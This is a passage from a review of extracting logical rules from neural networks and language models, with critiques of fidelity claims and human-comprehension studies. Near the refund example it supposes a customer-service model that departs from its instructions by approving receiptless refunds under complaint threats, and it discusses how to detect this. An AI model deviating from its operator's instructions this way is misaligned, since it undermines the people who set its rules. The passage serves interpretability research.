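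| Alzheimer's, toxicity | 12 / 42 | 2 / 3 | 94% / 90% |

The rules are longer than they look because each feature has its own definition. One published explanation from the cancer data uses five features, which contain 12 conditions when written out in terms of atoms, rings and laboratory results.

Agreement with the network on three neighbours is weak evidence for a rule. In the cancer example, about 400 features were true of the molecule, and a close neighbour would share nearly all of them. If the network gives every neighbour the same output, almost any one of those features makes a rule that fits perfectly. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that the neighbourhoods contain a reasonable mix of both outputs on average, but the average would be just as balanced if half the neighbourhoods were entirely positive and half entirely negative.

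On DssTox, the rules may be no better than a constant answer. In the wider neighbourhoods, the network gave about 0.13 positive outputs for every negative one, so always answering "negative" would have matched the network on roughly 88% of neighbours, compared with 85% for the rules. On the other datasets, which were more balanced, the rules did much better than a constant answer.

Several rules often matched the network's behaviour on the neighbours equally well. To choose among them, the researchers had a chemistry expert rank the predicates by relevance and preferred rules with more relevant predicates. With the smaller neighbourhoods, the ranking affected the choice of rule for 82% of the mutation explanations and 77% of the cancer explanations.

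### From pictures to facts

To explain image networks, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, obtained predicates from the networks' internal activations. They made pictures of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their normal places or mixed up, and trained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 to accept the normal faces. All three networks were more than 99% accurate on 1,998 test pictures.

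Each layer of such a network computes a grid that corresponds roughly to the picture, with a list of numbers at each position. A concept detector checks whether these numbers indicate, for example, a nose. If v is the list of numbers in a small window of the grid, the detector reports a nose when

w · v > t

where w is a list of weights and t is a threshold. Training adjusts w and t and leaves the network itself unchanged. The whole method has five steps:

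1. Train detectors for eyes, noses and mouths on about 450 pictures in which the correct areas are marked. Rabold and colleagues trained 15 versions of each detector at each layer, averaged them because single versions were unstable, and kept the best layer.
2. Run the detectors on a new picture. Keep the largest area that each one reports, or the two largest for eyes, and take the middle of the area as the position of that part.
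3. Turn the positions into facts. Part A is above part B if it is higher in the picture and its horizontal distance from B is at most twice its vertical distance. A similar test defines "left of".
4. Choose 50 pictures that the network accepts and 50 that it rejects, taking those where it is least certain.
5. Give Aleph the facts, with the network's outputs as labels.

Aleph returned one rule for each network. The rule for VGG16 was:

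face(F) ← contains(F,A), isa(A,nose), contains(F,B), isa(B,mouth), top_of(A,B), contains(F,C), top_of(C,A)

A picture satisfies the rule if it contains a nose above a mouth and something else above the nose. The rule has eight literals, so the researchers must have raised Aleph's default limit of four. Aleph found the same rule for ResNeXt-50. On the 1,998 test pictures, the rules had a fidelity of 99.60% for VGG16 (8 disagreements), 99.75% for ResNeXt-50 (5) and 99.05% for AlexNet (19). The test pictures included the 100 that Aleph learned from, but even if all the disagreements were among the other 1,898, the lowest fidelity would still be about 99.0%.

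Every face has two eyes, one nose and one mouth, which always occupy the same four places. The networks didn't have to distinguish left eyes from right ones, so there are only 12 possible arrangements, one of which is normal. If the detectors locate every part correctly, the rule for VGG16 accepts the normal arrangement and rejects the other 11. "Something above the nose" is enough because the only parts left are eyes. The rule would also accept a picture with an ear above the nose, but nobody knows whether the network would.

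The rule for AlexNet is odder because it requires some part to be above the nose, above the mouth and to the left of the nose, but doesn't require the nose to be above the mouth. If only the nose and mouth swap places, the left eye is still above both, so the rule rejects the face only if the eye is too far above the nose to count as being to its left. That depends on the proportions of the face, which may explain some of AlexNet's extra disagreements.

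High fidelity was also nearly guaranteed. Because the networks were over 99% accurate, any rule that classified the faces correctly would have agreed with them on more than 98% of the pictures, even if Aleph had never seen the networks' outputs. A better test would be whether the rules reproduce the networks' mistakes, which Lal and Mithal measured for their own rules. Rabold and colleagues don't report this, but the networks made too few mistakes for the test to have been very informative.

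### When a detector is wrong

If the nose detector marks a cheek as a nose, Aleph receives an incorrect predicate and treats the error like a noisy label. More examples don't help, since the detector will make the same kind of mistake on them.

Suppose each detector puts its part in the wrong place 5% of the time, and any such mistake on a normal face makes the rule reject it. A rule that mentions three parts will then reject about 14% of normal faces. If half of all pictures are normal faces, fidelity can't exceed about 93%. For a rule that mentions ten parts, the limit falls to about 80%. Mistakes on mixed-up faces matter less, because a wrong position rarely makes such a face look normal.

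The results suggest that the real detectors misplaced parts much less often than this. The rule and VGG16 disagreed only eight times in total, so wrong positions can have made the rule miss at most eight of the faces that the network accepted. This is surprising, because the areas the detectors marked were not very accurate. The researchers divided the area where the detected and true regions overlap by the total area the two cover, so a perfect detector scores 1. AlexNet's nose detector scored 0.23 and VGG16's eye detector scored 0.35. But the method uses only the middle of each area, and the four places on a face are far apart. In a crowded scene, equally rough detectors would probably confuse which block rests on which.

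When it builds facts, the method also assumes that every picture has exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes. If a face had two noses, only the larger detected area would become a fact, so no rule could refer to the other.

A detector can also work well even if the network doesn't use the concept it detects. The three networks had already learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs, so their activations probably contain much information that this task doesn't need. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts they chose may not match the features the network uses. They suggest starting with a larger set of concepts and using the ILP system to filter out the irrelevant ones. This would make each bottom clause longer and the search slower.

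*HyDI* and other work take the same general approach. CoReX (Finzel and colleagues, 2024) combines concepts and relations in the same way, and its tests include the same mixed-up faces.

### Rules for a single picture

LIME-Aleph explains one picture at a time and doesn't need access to the network's activations. It builds on LIME, which finds the patches of a picture that matter by hiding patches and recording how the output changes. Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, describes how LIME-Aleph then takes a few of the most important patches, names their colours and records their relative positions. Next, it swaps pairs of patches, runs the network on each altered picture and gives the results to Aleph as positive and negative examples.

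The test pictures were grids with cyan, green and blue blocks on a red background. In one task, the network had to accept a picture if a green block was to the left of a blue one. Aleph found exactly this rule, with six literals, starting from either of two accepted pictures.

In the other task, a picture had to contain a tower with a blue block at the bottom and a green and a cyan block stacked on it in either order. Using three patches, LIME-Aleph produced the rule that a cyan block rests on something. Using four, it produced the rule that a cyan block is somewhere above a blue one. Both rules are too general, and neither mentions the green block. This is hard to avoid because LIME-Aleph alters pictures by swapping two patches, which never removes a block. No altered picture could therefore show that the green block was necessary. Replacing some blocks with background would have supplied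 the missing examples.

An even earlier test by Rabold and colleagues used a formula instead of a network to label drawings of ancient graves. From 20 drawings, Aleph induced the rule that a grave belongs to the Iron Age if it faces north, but under the formula, facing north is never enough on its own.

*Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, 2023), a master's thesis written in 2018, applied a version of LIME-Aleph to Inception V3, a network that recognises about 1,000 kinds of objects and animals. The network gave one photograph a 99.9% probability of showing a goldfish. Rabold made 199 copies of the photograph with random patches covered, and counted a copy as positive if the network still gave "goldfish" a probability of at least 25%. The automatic vocabulary described each patch only by its name, colour and size.

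Aleph's best rule, that the picture has an olive patch and a chocolate-coloured one, covered 159 positive examples and 5 negative ones. Another rule was that patch 15 is visible, which doesn't apply to any other photograph. Since at least 159 of the 200 examples were positive, always answering "goldfish" would have agreed with the network at least 79.5% of the time. The network may well respond to fins and scales, but a rule learner with a vocabulary of patches and colours can't express that. Rabold also built a tool that lets people choose the vocabulary by labelling the patches themselves.

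### How small the tasks are

The learners came closest to describing a whole network when the researchers had built the task from a short rule.

| Experiment | What the network judges | Built from a short rule? | What the rules describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paçacı and colleagues | whether to stop at a traffic light | yes | one of the three colours |
| Rabold and colleagues | whether a face is normal | yes | the whole task |
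| Rabold, blocks | how coloured blocks are arranged | yes | one picture and its variants |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | properties of molecules | no | one molecule and its neighbours |
| Rabold, goldfish | what a photograph shows | no | one photograph and its variants |

Only the experiment with faces produced rules for everything the network was supposed to do, and that task has 12 possible arrangements. Rabold et al. and Paçacı et al. both call their experiments a proof of concept. When a researcher builds a task from a short rule and trains a network to near-perfect accuracy on it, the network's behaviour on that task is bound to have a short description. The experiments show that a learner can find this description, at least with a suitable vocabulary, but not how often one exists for networks trained on other tasks.

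These studies also provide almost no evidence about compression. Srinivasan and colleagues chose rules by fidelity and then relevance, and CNPInduce searched for programs without errors. Aleph's default score does not depend on rule length, and the graves and goldfish experiments replaced it with scores that depend on how much each picture differs from the original. Compression could hardly have supported more than one or two rules anyway, because the faces experiment had only 100 examples and the driving experiment had a dozen.

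### Networks built for reading

Another approach is to design the network so that someone can read a formula directly from its weights. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Training pushes every weight towards −1, 0 or 1. A unit with two inputs x and y, both with a weight of 1, then computes "and" if its bias is −1:

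max(0, x + y − 1)

For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With a bias of 0, the unit computes "or" instead:

min(1, x + y)

A weight of −1 negates an input. A unit with p weights of 1 and n weights of −1 computes "and" if its bias is 1 − p, and "or" if its bias is n. Mingard's networks, in which every hidden unit was a rule, computed "and" the same way.

If every unit fits one of these patterns, the formula computes the same function as the network, so fidelity is 1 without any testing. But whole-number weights don't guarantee that every unit will fit. A unit with eleven weights of 1 and a bias of −5 computes the majority of 11 bits, which is neither an "and" nor an "or". The method tries to break such units into smaller ones. If no combination matches exactly, it uses the closest one it finds, and the formula is again an approximation.

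Lehmann and colleagues' method is a counterexample to the paper's claim that rules extracted after training always leave a gap, though it is practical only for tiny networks.

Making the formulas exactly readable greatly reduced accuracy. The paper compares three training methods on six small datasets, with ten attempts each. The best of the three averaged between 60% and 71% accuracy on each dataset. On most of the datasets, one method produced networks that gave every input the same output. The method that gives the most readable formulas never reached whole-number weights in its ten attempts on breast cancer data.

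A formula for heart disease looks more promising. It uses five of the 22 available features and is 85% accurate on patients that the network had not seen. But the ten attempts reported for that training method all scored 60%, so the formula must come from a different run and doesn't show what the method usually produces.

The paper identifies only one formula as readable without approximation. It comes from MONK-3, an artificial benchmark about robots with six attributes, such as body shape and jacket colour. The formula accepts a robot if neither of two conditions holds, one about its body and one about its jacket. It is 97.2% accurate on the 432 test robots, and the paper attributes the other 2.8% to errors in the labels.

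The benchmark's definition suggests a different explanation. A robot is positive if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if its jacket is green and it is holding a sword. The designers added noise to the training labels only. A formula that captures only the first rule misses robots with an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword. The remaining attributes have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of values, so the formula misses 12 of the 432 possible robots, or 2.8%. The formula therefore seems to describe its network perfectly, and the network seems to have learned only one of the two rules.

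## Can short rules describe what language models do?

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). It handles too many kinds of text for a few rules to describe all of its behaviour, so researchers have described parts of it: an internal feature, a skill such as arithmetic, or a type of choice. Very little of this work uses a search like Progol's. Most of it ranks or filters candidate rules taken from the model's weights, a researcher's list or another language model.

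### Rules for attention features

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which take weighted averages over positions. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that describe the output of every head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. For each head, they first trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the head's output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They then looked for rules that predict when a given feature is active.

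One feature in the first layer is active at the word "then" if "If" came earlier in the text. As a definite clause, this is:

active(T) ← token(T,then), before(U,T), token(U,if)

Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule. They also describe absence rules. For example, another feature is active at "com" when "://" came earlier, unless the text also contains "twitter". Attention weights add up to one, so a token that attracts a lot of attention leaves less for the others. Here "twitter" attracts more attention than "://" and does nothing to activate the feature. Counting rules depend on how often something appears. For example, one feature tends to be more active when the word "games" occurs several times.

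Progol could express the skip-gram rule in this vocabulary, but the absence rule would need a suitable form of negation, because adding "twitter" to a text only adds facts, just as adding a yellow block to a scene did. Counting rules would need a predicate like `count`.

Friedman and colleagues worked from the weights instead of searching for rule bodies in this way. Nearly all their candidates had the skip-gram form, a pair of input features. The 24,576 input features make about 604 million pairs. For each output feature, the method keeps the 100 input features that activate it most strongly and, for each of these, the 100 features that direct the most attention to it. It then ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by their weights or by how much a small change in each pair's strength would affect the output feature. The length of the description is the number of pairs the researcher decides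 to keep.

About 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well, though features in later layers need more rules, and the rules fit them less closely. The paper presents precision and recall as curves and gives no single accuracy figure. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had a distracting token like "twitter". Adding such tokens to the start of a text made the feature less active, and extra copies reduced its activity further. The word "unless" in an absence rule therefore simplifies a gradual effect.

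A hundred rules with four literals each is a long description of one feature. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads with 2,048 features each, so at this rate the attention features alone would take about 29 million rules, for a model with about 124 million parameters.

The test was also easier than predicting the feature in ordinary text, because it used equal numbers of active and inactive examples, and the active ones were those where the feature was strongest. Suppose a rule set matches 90% of the active positions and 5% of the inactive ones. On a balanced test, about 95% of the positions it matches are active. If the feature is active at only one position in a thousand, that share falls below 2%.

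Another way to describe attention is to write a program for each head. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, gave a language model summaries of where a head attends and asked it for Python code that would reproduce the pattern. They chose the best program for each head from all those generated. The overlap between real and predicted attention weights averaged 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for the larger Llama-3B.

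They also found that replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 16% across three models. In one of them, TinyLlama, deleting the same heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone, so successful replacement there is weak evidence that the programs are right. The programs' length also understates their complexity, because they can call spaCy and NLTK, two libraries for analysing language.

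### Arithmetic by many small patterns

Llama3-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, adds two numbers between 0 and 300 correctly 97% of the time. Someone who only saw its answers could describe them with one rule:

answer(A,B,C) ← plus(A,B,C)

This rule has two literals and a fidelity of 97%, but it doesn't show how the model gets its answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a large collection of narrow patterns rather than something like the column addition that children learn.

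They first replaced the activity of individual parts of the model with those parts' activity on a different problem, to see which ones affected the answer. This identified a circuit of a few attention heads and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. When they held everything outside the circuit at its average activity, the score for the correct answer kept 96% of its strength. In the later layers, only about 200 neurons per layer mattered much for each of the four arithmetic operations, or 3,200 per operation in total.

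Many of these neurons respond to a simple property of the problem. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond to a particular digit in the result, or to whether an operand is even. Several of these patterns together can be enough to solve a problem, though no single one is. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, another of results ending in 8, and a third of results with 5 as the tens digit. Only 158 fits all three.

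To count these patterns, Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of types by looking at the neurons, then had a program compare every important neuron with this fixed list. A neuron matched a pattern if the pattern applied to at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched, and the researchers could not identify a pattern for the rest. They did not search for the shortest set of patterns.

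The 96% is the fidelity of the whole circuit, including the parts that nobody has described with patterns, and the 91% is a share of neurons. Neither figure is the fidelity of the patterns. Nikankin and colleagues didn't write the patterns out as rules and check how often they give the model's answer. They did show that the neurons matter, since switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the pattern applied, and by less on other problems.

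The rule with `plus` leaves out the model's mistakes. There are 90,601 additions of two numbers from 0 to 300, so an error rate of 3% means roughly 2,700 exceptions. A list of which patterns apply to a problem wouldn't predict these mistakes either, because problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong, so one would also need the strength of every neuron's effect, which makes the description much longer.

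Training may favour simple functions, and addition is simple, but this network computes it in a complicated way. Nikankin and colleagues found similar results in three other models, including the larger Llama3-70B. All four read a number like 226 as a single token, and the researchers caution that models that read one digit at a time may work differently.

### Compressing choices into principles

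Companies often train language models on choices between two responses. In constitutional AI, a language model makes these choices by following a written list of principles, known as a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this, starting from the choices and looking for principles that would reproduce them. If p is the original set of choices and p(c) is the set that a language model makes when it follows constitution c, the aim is to find

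arg max agreement(p, p(c)), with at most n principles in c

Their method resembles Progol in some ways. A language model takes one choice at a time and proposes principles that could explain it, much as Progol builds candidates from a seed example. After merging similar proposals, the method applies each principle to all the choices and scores it by the number it gets right minus the number it gets wrong. This is Progol's p − n without the penalty for length. The method also discards principles that apply to less than 10% of the choices, then keeps the best few, usually five. Unlike Progol, it considers only the candidates that the language model proposes.

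Most of the choices in the experiments came from people, though one could use the same method on a model's choices. The table shows how many of the experimental choices GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reproduced with and without the principles.

| Choices | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, a set of general preferences | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval with every choice reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |
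| PRISM, people from one region | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, people from another region | 57.1% | 61.5% |

For AlpacaEval, the researchers used 65 choices to find the principles and 65 others to test them. The PRISM figures are weaker evidence, because the researchers tested those principles on the same choices they had used to find them.

On the original AlpacaEval choices, adding principles made the reconstruction slightly worse. GPT-4o's choices already matched most of the preferences, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the short list made it less sensitive to finer distinctions. The principles can still be informative. Several of the lists favoured responses with redundant information, which suggests that people were choosing longer answers. But several lists may fit the same choices equally well, so a list that reproduces the choices isn't necessarily the one people followed.

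### What the interpreting model contributes

The principles in these experiments are a few dozen words long, but reproducing the choices also requires knowing what the words mean, and here a language model supplies that knowledge. One of the prompts told the model to choose at random when no principle applied, but the researchers acknowledge that the setup relies on the model's own knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the principles.

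Suppose a model makes 1,000 choices between two replies, and a second model judges that the first picked the more polite reply in 950 of them. Listing the choices takes 1,000 bits. The principle "prefer the more polite reply" takes 50 bits, at ten bits for each of its five words, and identifying the 50 exceptions takes another 292. The total is 342 bits, but only if the receiver already has the second model. A receiver without it also needs a definition of "polite".

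One option is to send a list of 200 polite and rude words at 15 bits each, which takes 3,000 bits. Suppose that counting these words gives the right choice in 800 cases. Another option is to send the second model itself, which takes 128 billion bits if it has eight billion parameters of 16 bits each.

| Message | Principle | Definition of "polite" | Choices or exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
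| Every choice separately | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Principle, to a receiver with the model | 50 | 0 | 292 | 342 |
| Principle and word list | 50 | 3,000 | 727 | 3,777 |
| Principle and the model | 50 | 128 billion | 292 | 128 billion |

The word list would start to save bits after around 11,000 choices, while sending the model would take about 180 billion choices to do so. Counting the whole model's bits is too harsh if the receiver already has the model, and a human reader already knows a lot about politeness. But that reader may rank replies by politeness differently from the model. If the two rankings differ in a tenth of cases, a description that works well for the model will mislead the reader in many of those cases.

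The results depend heavily on which model interprets the principles. GPT-4o reproduced 66.4% of the reversed AlpacaEval choices using its principles, but the older GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced only 39.5% using the same ones, which is worse than chance. In another test, Findeis and colleagues used the list of principles that had worked best on the training choices. With that list, GPT-4o reproduced 70% of the test choices, while two models from Anthropic's Claude 3 family reproduced between 58% and 60%.

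With an empty list of principles, GPT-4o agrees with 72.6% of the original choices, more than the 68.5% it reaches with the five principles, so the 68.5% is not evidence that the principles carry the information. On the reversed choices, the principles raise agreement by almost 40 points, but reversing every choice GPT-4o makes without them gives 72.3%, which is more than the principles achieve. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to the model's preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", even on choices that the principles don't cover. If so, much of the description is GPT-4o's ordinary preferences reversed.

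The same problem arises with the concept detectors for images, and with any rule whose conditions need a trained model to check. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes a structured language for describing a language model's features, with conditions for exact tokens, different forms of a word and categories of meaning. A short program can check a text for the token "If", but checking whether a word belongs to a category such as illness takes at least a dictionary, and perhaps another language model.

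### Running a rule learner on a language model

*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) uses a logical rule learner to query models based on BERT, which fill in missing words. The learner chooses a combination of facts about a person's gender, occupation, location and period. A program turns the facts into a sentence, gives it to the model, and translates the answer back into logic. The learner starts with no rules, adds some when it finds negative examples, and removes those that positive examples contradict. Since nobody can confirm that the rules are correct for every input, the learner tests them on random batches.

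The method used by Blum and colleagues differs from Progol in having no bottom clause or compression score. It learns Horn rules, which here have a set of conditions and at most one conclusion. A Horn rule can't express that at least one of two things must be true, so Horn rules may not describe a network's behaviour exactly. The method therefore looks for the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that always hold for the network. The envelope can allow inputs that the network rejects. The extracted rules exposed gender biases about occupations.

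*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes a language model that evaluates other models' outputs. The paper's algorithm, GloVE, summarises explanations of individual decisions into a general policy made of rules. This is close to the goal of describing a network's choices, but GloVE starts from explanations, whereas Progol searches for rules that fit the outputs.

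No 2026 study appears to use ILP to describe a language model's outputs or features. Recent work that combines the two has other aims. In *ALBI* (2026), a language model proposes rules and a logic engine tests them, so the language model is part of the learner. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses Popper to learn a table of how relations combine, which a program then uses to check a language model's reasoning. The table describes the relations rather than the model. For example, it could state that a parent's brother is an uncle.

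*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) is a better guide to what an experiment might look like. It applies ILP to agents that have learned by trial and error. Each example pairs a situation with the action the agent took in it, and the rules describe when the agent takes each action.

A similar experiment on a language model would need a narrow decision, such as whether a customer-service model approves a refund. The investigator could choose the facts of each request first and then write the text from them, as Blum and colleagues did with their sentences. The learner would then have correct facts without relying on another model to read the text. One possible rule is:

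refund(R) ← receipt(R), days(R,D), at_most(D,30)

The investigator should give the model each request in several wordings, just as an image network should be given several pictures of one scene. If the model's decision changes with the wording, the investigator could add facts about the wording, such as whether the customer sounds angry, and then test the rules on new requests.

If the model was instructed to approve refunds within 30 days with a receipt, finding the rule above would show little more than that the model follows instructions. The interesting cases would be departures from those instructions. Suppose the model also approves cheap items without a receipt when the customer threatens to complain, and this accounts for 0.5% of requests. Progol would need more than 600 requests before it kept a three-condition rule for this behaviour. The investigator should report fidelity separately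 for requests where the model departs from its instructions, since a rule set that only restated the instructions could still score very highly overall.

The experiment is much harder if the output is a paragraph instead of a yes or no. Someone then has to decide which properties of the paragraph the rules should predict. If a language model identifies those properties, its errors and unstated knowledge become part of the examples.

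## Do short rule sets help people predict what a network will do?

A short rule set is useful to people only if they can apply it. One test is to show people the rules and ask them to predict the outputs for new inputs. In 1988 Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, called a learning system "ultra-strong" if it can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the examples alone. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested whether an ILP system could meet this standard.

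### Students and a made-up chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility to a group of people as their average accuracy in classifying new cases after they study the program briefly and put it away. Their main experiment used an invented chemistry with the structure of a family tree. A pair of substances belonged to the hidden concept if a chain of two links joined them, as with "grandparent", and each link could be either of two types. Metagol, an ILP system, learned four rules for this concept, containing 12 literals in total.

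The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew logic and Prolog. First, 22 of them tried to work out the concept from examples. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and only one got it right. Without that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. After seeing Metagol's rules, the same students averaged 5.24 on an equivalent set of questions. The other 21 students saw the rules without trying to find them first and averaged 4.33.

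Practice can't explain the second group's score, because those students took the test only once. But five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those would have earned about 2.5 points. The students who scored 1.76 probably left questions blank or answered "don't know", and some of their improvement may come from a greater willingness to answer. Even so, both groups with the rules scored well above 2.5.

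This experiment used exactly correct rules and readers trained in logic, but rules for a neural network are usually approximate, and many of their readers will never have seen Prolog.

### When explanations did harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players took turns claiming territories, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. An ILP system learned rules for positions that a player could win in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these rules into explanations with text and pictures. In the main comparison, half of the 58 people recruited online saw the explanations during training, and the other half saw only the correct moves.

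| Positions | What the learned rule says | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | make a move that wins | no clear effect |
| Win in two | make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none | better scores (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | make one pair, then reach a position that you can win in two | worse scores (p = 0.005) |

A pair here is two thirds of a winning line with the last territory still free.

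Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits to explain this pattern. One is that an explanation doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move doesn't help because following it just means looking for a winning move. The rule for winning in two moves does save work, because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply.

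The other limit is on the number of programs a person would have to search through to learn the rule. With m rule templates, p predicates and at most j conditions per clause, there are up to

mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

programs of n clauses. The researchers used m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number by 32. Four clauses allow about a million programs. The rule for winning in three has size seven, which allows about 34 billion. Above a person's limit, the theory predicts that an explanation does harm, because the person learns only part of it and plays badly.

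This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers estimated the limit (two clauses for people recruited online, four for students) from how much of the strategy participants in the same study could describe in writing, so it was not an independent prediction. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, and the benefit for winning in two moves would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three types of position.

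Later experiments from the same research group found little benefit. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught sorting to novices and analysed results from 79 of them. Explanations based on learned rules had no significant effect on scores, though teaching the easier skill first did. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used language models to turn learned programs into advice on finding faults in circuits. Among 144 participants, this advice gave no significant benefit in any of three domains. Brief explanations by experts did help people who had started well, but only in an exploratory subgroup analysis. Language models acting as judges had preferred the longer, generated explanations to the hand-written templates of earlier studies, so their ratings did not predict what people would learn.

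### People predicting a network

None of these experiments used rules extracted from a neural network, and no later study seems to have replicated either the 2018 gain or the 2020 harm with such rules. In the closest study, *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim trained small networks to judge wine and mushrooms from six attributes. They summarised each network both as a decision tree two or three levels deep and as a list of numerical weights for the attributes. They split 340 participants into groups that worked with the tree, the weights or a mixture of the two. Participants predicted the network's outputs, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory.

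With the tree in view, people in the tree group were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they were right 63.9% of the time for both, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had chosen the items so that the tree matched the network on 90% of them, so following it perfectly would have given a score of 90%. Misreading the tree therefore lowered scores more than the tree's mismatches with the network did. The extra level made no significant difference. These figures overstate how well readers in general would do, since the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check.

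People did much worse when they had to flip the network's output by changing one attribute. For wine, those with the tree succeeded 26.8% of the time and those with the weights 43.6%. The tree's thresholds often differed from the points where the network's output changed, and people with the tree tended to make small changes. A rule set can thus predict most outputs correctly without reliably showing what would alter them.

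The study had no group that saw only the network's answers, so we can't tell how much the trees added to ordinary practice. We also can't tell whether rules are better than weights, because rules did better for mushrooms with the explanation in view but worse for wine from memory. Earlier comparisons conflict too. According to *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024), Hase and Bansal found that LIME helped people predict the behaviour of models of tabular data more than Anchors, a rule-based method, did.

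People may like rules that don't help them, so asking for their opinion can't replace testing them on a task. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people who judged loan applications with an AI's help rated rules the simplest and most satisfying explanations and felt most confident with them, but the rules did not significantly improve their decisions. A survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), reports that rules often make people rely more on a model's predictions, even wrong ones.

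### Why literal count is an imperfect measure

Compare R1 with a rule that uses an invented predicate:

accept(S) ← has(S,A), colour(A,red), on(A,B), colour(B,blue)

accept(S) ← has(S,A), colour(A,red), inv1(A,B), colour(B,blue)

Both have five literals, so Progol's score treats them as equally complex. But nobody can apply the second rule without finding out what inv1 means. Suppose the learner invented it with this definition:

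inv1(A,B) ← on(A,C), on(C,B)

The second rule then accepts a scene if a red block is two levels above a blue one. Counting the predicate's definition raises the rule's length to eight, which is a fairer measure. However, renaming the predicate to two_above would make the rule much easier to read without changing its length.

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested the effect of names on 78 students, using four family relations. Students understood programs with familiar names such as "mother" better than the same programs with names such as "q1". Inventing a predicate for "parent" shortened the program for "great-grandparent" from 32 literals to 8, but it raised scores only when the names were unfamiliar and students did not have to name the relation first. That gain was about 1.6 points out of 7 and only marginally significant.

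The hardest program was "ancestor", which is recursive. Students averaged about 4.2 out of 7 on it, though it had only 9 or 10 literals, depending on the version. They averaged about 6.2 on "great-grandparent", even though half of them saw the version with 32 literals. Students always saw "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have lowered their scores, but following a rule that calls itself is harder than reading eight similar rules.

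The length of a rule set affects how quickly people can use it. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 undergraduates made predictions using several kinds of rule model, and the most concise kind took them less than half as long as two of the others. The students were least accurate with ordered lists joined by "else if", perhaps because a reader has to check that every earlier rule fails, which is work that a count of literals doesn't measure. People don't necessarily find shorter rules more believable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) collected 1,002 judgments on pairs of rules and found that people preferred the longer rule on two datasets and had no general preference for the shorter one.

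### Rival rule sets

Even readers who apply a rule set perfectly may be applying the wrong one. Let above(A,B) mean that A is anywhere higher than B in the same stack, and compare R1 with this rule:

accept(S) ← has(S,A), colour(A,red), above(A,B), colour(B,blue)

It is the same length as R1 and gives the same output on every scene whose stacks are at most two blocks high. The two rules give different outputs for a stack with a red block on top, a green one in the middle and a blue one at the bottom. If 2% of scenes contain such a stack, a random sample of 100 scenes has a 13% chance of including none of them. Progol would then score the two rules equally, and a reader who saw only one wouldn't know the other existed.

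Rule sets can disagree more when they are approximate. Two that each match the network on 95% of sampled inputs can disagree with each other on up to 10% of them, and they could disagree on every input unlike those in the sample.

### Matching outputs without matching the mechanism

A rule set that agrees with the network on every query still describes only the network's outputs. Suppose one network locates the blocks in a picture and determines which rests on which, while another only detects whether a red patch is directly above a blue patch. Both agree with R1 on pictures taken from the side. But when the camera is raised, a red block standing behind a blue one can appear directly above it, and the second network then accepts the scene.

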